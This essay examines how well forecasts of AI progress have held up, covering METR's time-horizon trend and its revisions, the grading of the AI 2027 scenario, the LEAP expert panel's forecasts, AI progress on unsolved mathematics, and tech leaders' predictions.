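Because benchmark scores level off as they near 100%, many forecasters since 2025 have instead extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has no upper limit. METR, which ran the trial of software developers, introduced this measure in March 2025. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin writes that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, but Witkin thinks it provides almost no evidence about such AI.

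### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Some tasks take seconds. One of the longest, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts 23 hours 37 minutes, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

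An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the log odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

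When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). Between the 80% and 50% horizons, task length doubles about two and a half times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.57. At that rate, GPT-5 would have a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

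A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

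### The seven-month trend and its revisions

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. They saw no slowdown that would justify an S-curve, and small changes in the early data would greatly change the level at which such a curve flattened.

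In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time depends on both the set of tasks and the first year included in the fit:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
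| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the revised figure for the whole period still uses their old results.)

METR's revision of its task set made progress since 2023 look faster, although the models were the same. On the revised tasks, one version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% shorter than before and GPT-5's was 55% longer, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better but thinks its mix of difficulty is slightly different. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

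### Testing the trends on a later model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a little over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. The table shows the horizons a forecaster would have predicted for that date by extrapolating from each of three earlier models, assuming a doubling every seven months, every four months or every 89 days. The starting horizons are those METR published in January 2026.

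| Starting model | Starting horizon | Seven months | Four months | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 3 hours | 7 hours | 15 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5 hours | 11 hours | 20 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 6 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |

The seven-month trend is too slow from every starting point, by a factor of about two to four. The four-month trend is also too slow, and the 89-day trend is too fast, but neither is off by more than a factor of about 1.7.

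The comparison unfairly favors the 89-day trend, because METR calculated it in January 2026 from data that included all three starting models. In March 2025 a forecaster had only the seven-month trend and the remark that progress might have accelerated. A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of four months because of that remark would have come reasonably close.

It is hard to say how close, because the measurement is so uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee could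 not tell whether this apparent acceleration was real.

The starting values are also uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and a seven-month trend starting at 106 minutes reaches 5.4 hours, just inside the range for Opus 4.6. This comparison probably makes the slow trend look more plausible than it is. The intervals describe how much the estimates might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR gave both models largely the same tasks, so many of the errors should affect both horizons in the same direction.

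METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after it published the starting values in the table. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the starting horizons were 20% shorter, every forecast in the table would be 20% lower, so the seven-month trend would miss by more and the 89-day trend by less.

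When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November it had added tasks that take people much longer than the original ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

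A second, rougher test extends the trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Astra's release in September 2026. The seven-month trend gives about 6 hours, the four-month trend 24 hours and the 89-day trend 76 hours. The reported figure of "about a week", taken as 40 working hours, again lies between the two faster trends. That figure is loose and comes from a news report, and the tasks have changed, but neither problem is likely to explain why the seven-month trend is too low by a factor of more than six.

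### Could the measuring scale explain the speed-up?

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

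An error that grows with task length would affect the trend. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, its recorded times underestimate the length of hard tasks more than easy ones. It has then underestimated the newest models' horizons most, and the true doubling time is shorter than published.

Longer tasks are also not always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

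Models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, when the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, had already passed the easy stretch, so Fithian's finding does not explain why horizons grew to 12 hours in the following year, doubling every 97 days.

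### Could anyone have known that the faster trend would last?

Progress also sped up in 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on human working times. The index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

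Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 started from o1's score of 142 and didn't know which rate would continue. By August 2025, the old rate would have given 147 and the new rate 152. GPT-5 scored 150, about halfway between them. By September 2026, the old rate would have given 156 and the new rate 168. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By the time the scores clearly favored the new rate, more than a year and a half had passed and the forecast was no longer much use.

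At the end of 2024, forecasters also had good reason to distrust a new trend based on a few models. People who look for a change of pace after seeing the data can try many starting dates, and one of them is likely to show a steep trend by chance. Forecasters had already made wrong predictions by extrapolating the burst in training compute before 2018 and the later pause in spending.

The reason to expect a lasting change was that OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers had used little compute for this, so they could increase the amount quickly for a while. That implied rapid progress for a year or two, then a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the training budget. Nobody could have known how long the faster rate would last, but forecasters could see that it might continue,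 and those who used only the seven-month trend gave that possibility too little weight.

Forecasters faced a similar problem in November 2026. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index and included unreleased models. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was now probably causing most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

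The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that progress will soon become much faster still. He notes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

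Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A year of faster progress at one company is stronger evidence than forecasters had in 2024, but it is still a short period to extrapolate from.

### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, which relied partly on extrapolating task length, describes month by month how AI might develop until the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, or far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. In February 2026, its authors graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

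A pace of 65% means that events which took 65 days in the scenario took 100 days in reality, not that 65% of the predictions came true. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario its value reached $500 billion in June 2025, but it actually did so in October. Two months of predicted growth took about six, which is a pace of one third. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

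The overall figure depends on the averaging method. AI Futures Project first averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the details. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Suppose, for example, that six predictions in one category are exactly on pace, and two other categories each contain one prediction with a pace of 30%. The average across categories is 53%, while the mean of the eight predictions is 83% and their median is 100%.

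The authors prefer the average across categories. That is reasonable if the predictions in one category mostly measure the same thing, since counting them separately would treat one success as several. But the result depends on how someone chooses to group the predictions.

Averaging speeds also makes delays look smaller than averaging waiting times does. If one measure moves at half the predicted pace and another at one and a half times that pace, their average pace matches the prediction. But progress predicted to take 12 months would take 24 months on the first measure and 8 on the second, an average of 16.

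These choices matter because the authors use the pace to reschedule the scenario's later events. At 65%, the events of 2027 take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, they would take place between about May 2027 and July 2028. The authors expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, so they add further delay and arrive at mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the speed of events, not their sequence. Benchmark scores from 2025 provide little evidence for that assumption, because the scenario's most dramatic claims concern AI systems that do not yet exist.

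The measured pace for task length depends even more on the choice of comparison, because the graph published with AI 2027 contained an error. METR's 80% horizons grew at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model that the graph was supposed to show. The 66% figure measures how well the published forecast did. The 104% figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model, if one accepts the authors' later account of what they had meant to publish.

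How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is graded. The published graph showed the 80% horizon reaching about four hours by the end of 2025. When METR measured only 25 minutes for GPT-5 that August, a commenter replying to tdo called the result strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating trend and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. By Naam's account, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. On that figure, the graph was early by months, a smaller error than the GPT-5 result had suggested.

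Other grades have risen since February. In July 2026, with more data, the authors raised their overall estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. In February they had also judged that AI was contributing less to AI research than the scenario predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its contribution in early 2025. After METR's November report on Anthropic, thezvi concluded that AI's speedup of research was several months ahead of the scenario.

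The authors graded their own work, so their results call for some caution, although they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these are easier to grade generously. For instance, one predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use in mid-2025. Another predicted that programming agents would take instructions through workplace chat and make large changes on their own. The authors counted this as right in spirit, though they doubted that many people used agents through chat. If the overall pace of progress was 65% or 75% of what the scenario predicted, as they estimated, *AI 2027* was too fast about 2025 but much closer than a forecast of little progress would have been.

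### Task length in real work

All these tests compare extrapolations with METR's measurements. Several critics doubt that the measurements describe useful work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a system that fails half the time isn't reliable, and that METR's chart covers only software tasks. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It can't measure a 99% horizon well, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

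Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are artificial. A program can score each one, the agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and few tasks limit its resources or penalise mistakes. METR's own paper lists these differences from real work. Witkin also criticises METR for basing its human completion times on a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

Naam's criticism in November 2026 was more specific, because OpenAI and Google had begun to publish data on how well agents do research tasks inside the companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools.

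For comparison, he estimated the horizons that METR's chart would imply for the same models. Among the models METR has tested, every five extra points on Epoch AI's index has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending this relationship gives horizons 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

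If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He argues that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the scenario implied. If that continued, AI would reach the long research tasks in the forecasts many years later than predicted.

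OpenAI's data give a more mixed picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can draw a logistic curve like METR's through these two points for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. The results are rough:

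| Success rate | Task length in March 2026 | Task length in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of the two data points. Still, they suggest that Naam can be right about the 80% horizon even though agents have improved quickly on long tasks. Success on short tasks may have stayed low for reasons that have little to do with length. If 10% of the assignments were impossible to complete as written, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for this, but any such adjustment is uncertain.

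Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. This would hold down the measured success rate even if agents got better at every kind of task. METR's second developer trial had a similar problem, and became unreliable when developers withheld the tasks on which AI helped most. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but only by leaving out much of what makes real work difficult.

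METR had warned of a gap before Naam measured it. Its human times come from people who are new to each task, like a new employee or a freelance contractor, and an expert who knows the project can finish much sooner. According to Naam, METR thought this could change the time by up to a factor of ten. METR had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests. It expected horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. As Naam acknowledges, *AI 2027* had used METR's definition of task length and had said that real work might differ considerably.

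These caveats show that METR and AI 2027 did not overlook the problem, but they don't explain the whole gap, since a factor of ten would still leave about a threefold difference at OpenAI. The horizons METR measured thus grew faster than the seven-month trend predicted, but the horizons the trend implied were too long if read as the length of research tasks that agents could reliably do inside a company.

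A single horizon may not describe such work well. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Changes in the mix of tasks could therefore move the overall success rate from month to month.

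In its November update, METR also tried to measure work without a checkable answer. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because a developer can't automatically tell which attempts succeeded. It is therefore risky to assume that AI will improve at them as fast as it has at programming.

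## Expert panels and company leaders, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risk, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, but LEAP goes back to the same people, so its organisers can build up a track record for each of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three rounds. By then 339 experts had completed at least one round, including 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

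Each round has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a round, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts. For questions about a quantity, respondents give the values they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expresses.

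The experts who joined differed somewhat from those the organisers invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the risks of AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Leading AI laboratories employed 8% of the respondents and 18% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues gave under-represented groups more weight and found the results hardly changed. However, reweighting can't correct for differences of opinion within a group, for example if the laboratory employees who had time for a monthly survey expected slower progress than their colleagues.

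### The panel's forecasts and the results

Most of the panel's questions run to 2027, 2030 or later, but results have already exceeded some of the forecasts. Many of these results come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for | Median forecast | Result so far |
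|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | end of 2030 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 2026 | 14% (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3 hours (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

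The panel greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The best score was 19% when the panel made its forecasts in summer 2025. The median expert expected the odds of a correct answer to double 3.7 times in about five and a half years, but the odds doubled six times in just over a year.

Some of that gain may come from a change in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and the date of the 94% score suggests that it refers to this version. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem on the old version, the highest possible score was 58%, and the 40.7% that AI had reached by the end of 2025 meant it had solved about 70% of the sound problems. That assumption is extreme, since some errors were probably harmless. But it affects only the estimate of how fast AI improved during 2026, and the experts'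 date for a score of 75% was more than four years too late either way.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a changing set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 figure almost immediately. The institute gave 33% only as a lower bound on the final result, so it is consistent with Todd's figure of 53%.

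According to a comment on the institute's post, the score came from a set of 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so solving eight would give 53%, and the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two solved problems. According to the same comment, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, so AI as a whole had improved less than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

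The forecasts of METR's time horizon were closer, partly because they looked only eight months ahead. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The organisers told respondents that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year. Naam puts the same model at four hours, which would be above all three medians. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original trend, but the horizon had been growing faster than that for more than a year. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.3 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

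Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They forecast $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, about three times the run rate at the end of 2025, so they expected growth to slow after revenue had risen almost fivefold in a year. The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. But revenue rose from about $30 billion in December to $100 billion in July, doubling every four months, and at that pace it would reach about $235 billion by the end of the year.

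Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work, but overestimated how fast that use would grow. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. However, Murphy and colleagues had given respondents a starting value of 2% from a study whose later version implied about 4.1%. The forecasters therefore expected use to double, but it grew by about 40% from the revised value.

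The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test made up of forecasting questions. The median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the question. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that a July 2026 analysis suggested AI had drawn level with superforecasters. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Although the July analysis suggested parity rather than a win, the experts' and the public's dates now look too late.

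### Unsolved mathematics

Many forecasters expected AI to take much longer to solve problems that no mathematician had solved than to solve FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Mathematicians have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000.

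In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

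Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Sceptics pointed out that gifted students solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while mathematicians can spend a whole career on a Millennium Prize problem without solving it. One sceptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

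In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that formal validation could take several years. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem.

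Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the result they care about, but a successful check leaves little room for mistakes in the argument. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Todd counts hundreds of important problems as solved, which seems premature for the results without one. If even a modest share of the claims hold up, the forecast of 2054 was decades too late.

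Few people forecast a breakthrough like this. By June 2026, 17 people had answered Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median forecast for a published proof by an AI working alone was December 2035. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with predicting such a breakthrough in July 2025, and says Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Even if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, the panel's question will take years to resolve. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of Murphy's co-authors, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute must recognise the solution, which it does only if mathematicians generally accept it and at least two years have passed since publication. For the one problem already solved, recognition took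 about seven years. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced the solution without AI.

Under the two-year rule, only a solution published by the end of 2025 could have counted for 2027, and Mayland gave 2027 a 2% chance. The experts' 10% suggests that many of them overlooked the rule. Mayland gave 2030 a 40% chance, twice the panel's median, and Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast most.

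These rules can make a forecast look good even when the forecaster misjudged the technology. Todd calls his own estimate, a 7% chance by December 2027, "woefully off". If he was answering the panel's question, his estimate will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005. The 2030 question will be more informative. If the Clay Institute recognises an AI solution by then, the experts' 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.16.

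### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders choose their own subjects and wording, so few of their predictions can be scored. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five of the 12 predictions it tracks. It graded one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it graded as missed were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three by heads of AI companies.

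In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026. Fourteen months after the prediction, AI's share was close to 90% at a company that builds coding models, and there is no reason to think it was as high elsewhere. The change was slower than Amodei predicted, but anyone who expected the share at Anthropic to stay in the low single digits, where it was before February 2025, made a much larger error.

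In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger lists this as missed, which seems fair for the claim about what companies produce, but the claim about joining the workforce is too vague to score. Companies did buy agents in 2025, mostly for programming, but nobody has said how much an agent must do on its own to count as having joined the workforce.

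Elon Musk's prediction for 2025 is the clearest miss. In December 2024 he thought it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was still only an hour and a half. Musk also put the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Because that forecast is a probability, it can be scored if the question ever resolves, and its Brier score will be close to either the best or the worst possible.

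Hassabis came closer than any of them. The year and a half he forecast ended in July 2026, and OpenAI announced its solution to the same problem two months later. If the proof holds, he was nearly right about when AI would solve the problem, though he expected a different company to do it.

Other predictions are still open. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI that is broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The panel's forecasts are not fully comparable with Amodei's, because the panel's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists.

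On average, the panel's experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and condenses years of research into days or weeks. The organisers first reported the 23% as the probability of the scenario, but later corrected the report. A respondent who was certain that exactly 23% would choose the scenario would give the same answer as one who was very unsure.

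### Private information and commercial interest

The head of an AI company sees models months before the public does and knows how much compute the next training run will use. This knowledge probably helped Hassabis, who was describing work already under way. If it were decisive, people in the industry would probably forecast faster progress than outsiders, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the panel's industry members and its economists, computer scientists and policy experts. This is weak evidence, since only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and few of those 20 can know as much as the head of the company.

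Leaders also gain from sounding confident, because high expectations of AI help them raise money and recruit researchers, and a missed deadline seems to do them little harm. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that forecasts of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and made them very rich on a promise they have not kept. He blames people who fear AGI as well as those who promote it. His argument explains why the public hears so many early dates, but it doesn't show that the leaders disbelieve them.

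When Mayland read Hassabis's remark, he asked himself whether it was hyperbole or a serious report from someone who knew, and concluded that it deserved a good deal of weight. He was surprised that other panel members had apparently given it less, though some of them may never have seen it.

### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that over the past 18 months almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He thinks superforecasters and the public were furthest off, followed by AI experts. He thinks the forecasts that were too fast came mostly from company leaders, and were only slightly off. He says anyone who assumed that what those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

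A forecast is substantially wrong if its deadline has to be tripled. The rule extends Amodei's six months to September 2026, by which time Anthropic may well have reached 90% for its own code. It extends Musk's one year to three, so on this generous reading his prediction can't be judged wrong until the end of 2027. Todd's ranking could still be right. The median expert expected AI to take about five and a half years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, but it took little more than one, so the experts misjudged the time by a factor of four or more. However, leaders and panel members answered different questions, and a ranking of the two groups depends heavily on which predictions are compared.

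The date of Todd's article, October 2026, also favours his conclusion. All four forecasts in the table above have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, so events could already have shown them to be too slow, but not too fast. For example, the median expert expects driverless cars to provide about 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027, assuming that the share would roughly double each year because companies have to deal with regulators city by city. If he is right, the experts' forecast for 2027 is more than three times too high, but that error can't be counted yet.

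The choice of questions also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute writes them, drawing on research papers, forecasting platforms, statements by AI leaders and suggestions from respondents. Several of the questions Todd discusses concern mathematics or programming, where reinforcement learning works well. Todd attributes many of his own errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underrated small gains near the bottom of a benchmark's scale.

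FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's horizons and the unsolved problems therefore look more like one large surprise than four. Revenue is partly separate, although better models also attract customers. Todd scores five of his own formal forecasts, of which three fell within his ranges and two were much too slow. "Almost everyone" is also too strong, because Epoch AI found that the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath for 2025, even if the timing of the o3 announcement helped.

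Todd's conclusion doesn't extend to employment and economic growth. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect by now, and he agrees that none has appeared. They deserve only modest credit for this, because a forecast of no change would have been as accurate. Karger and Kuusela (2026) asked five groups about the future of the US economy. The median forecast was for 2.5% GDP growth, with small falls in the share of people in the labour force. The experts in their study disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Forecasters who come to expect such AI sooner may therefore change their economic forecasts very little.

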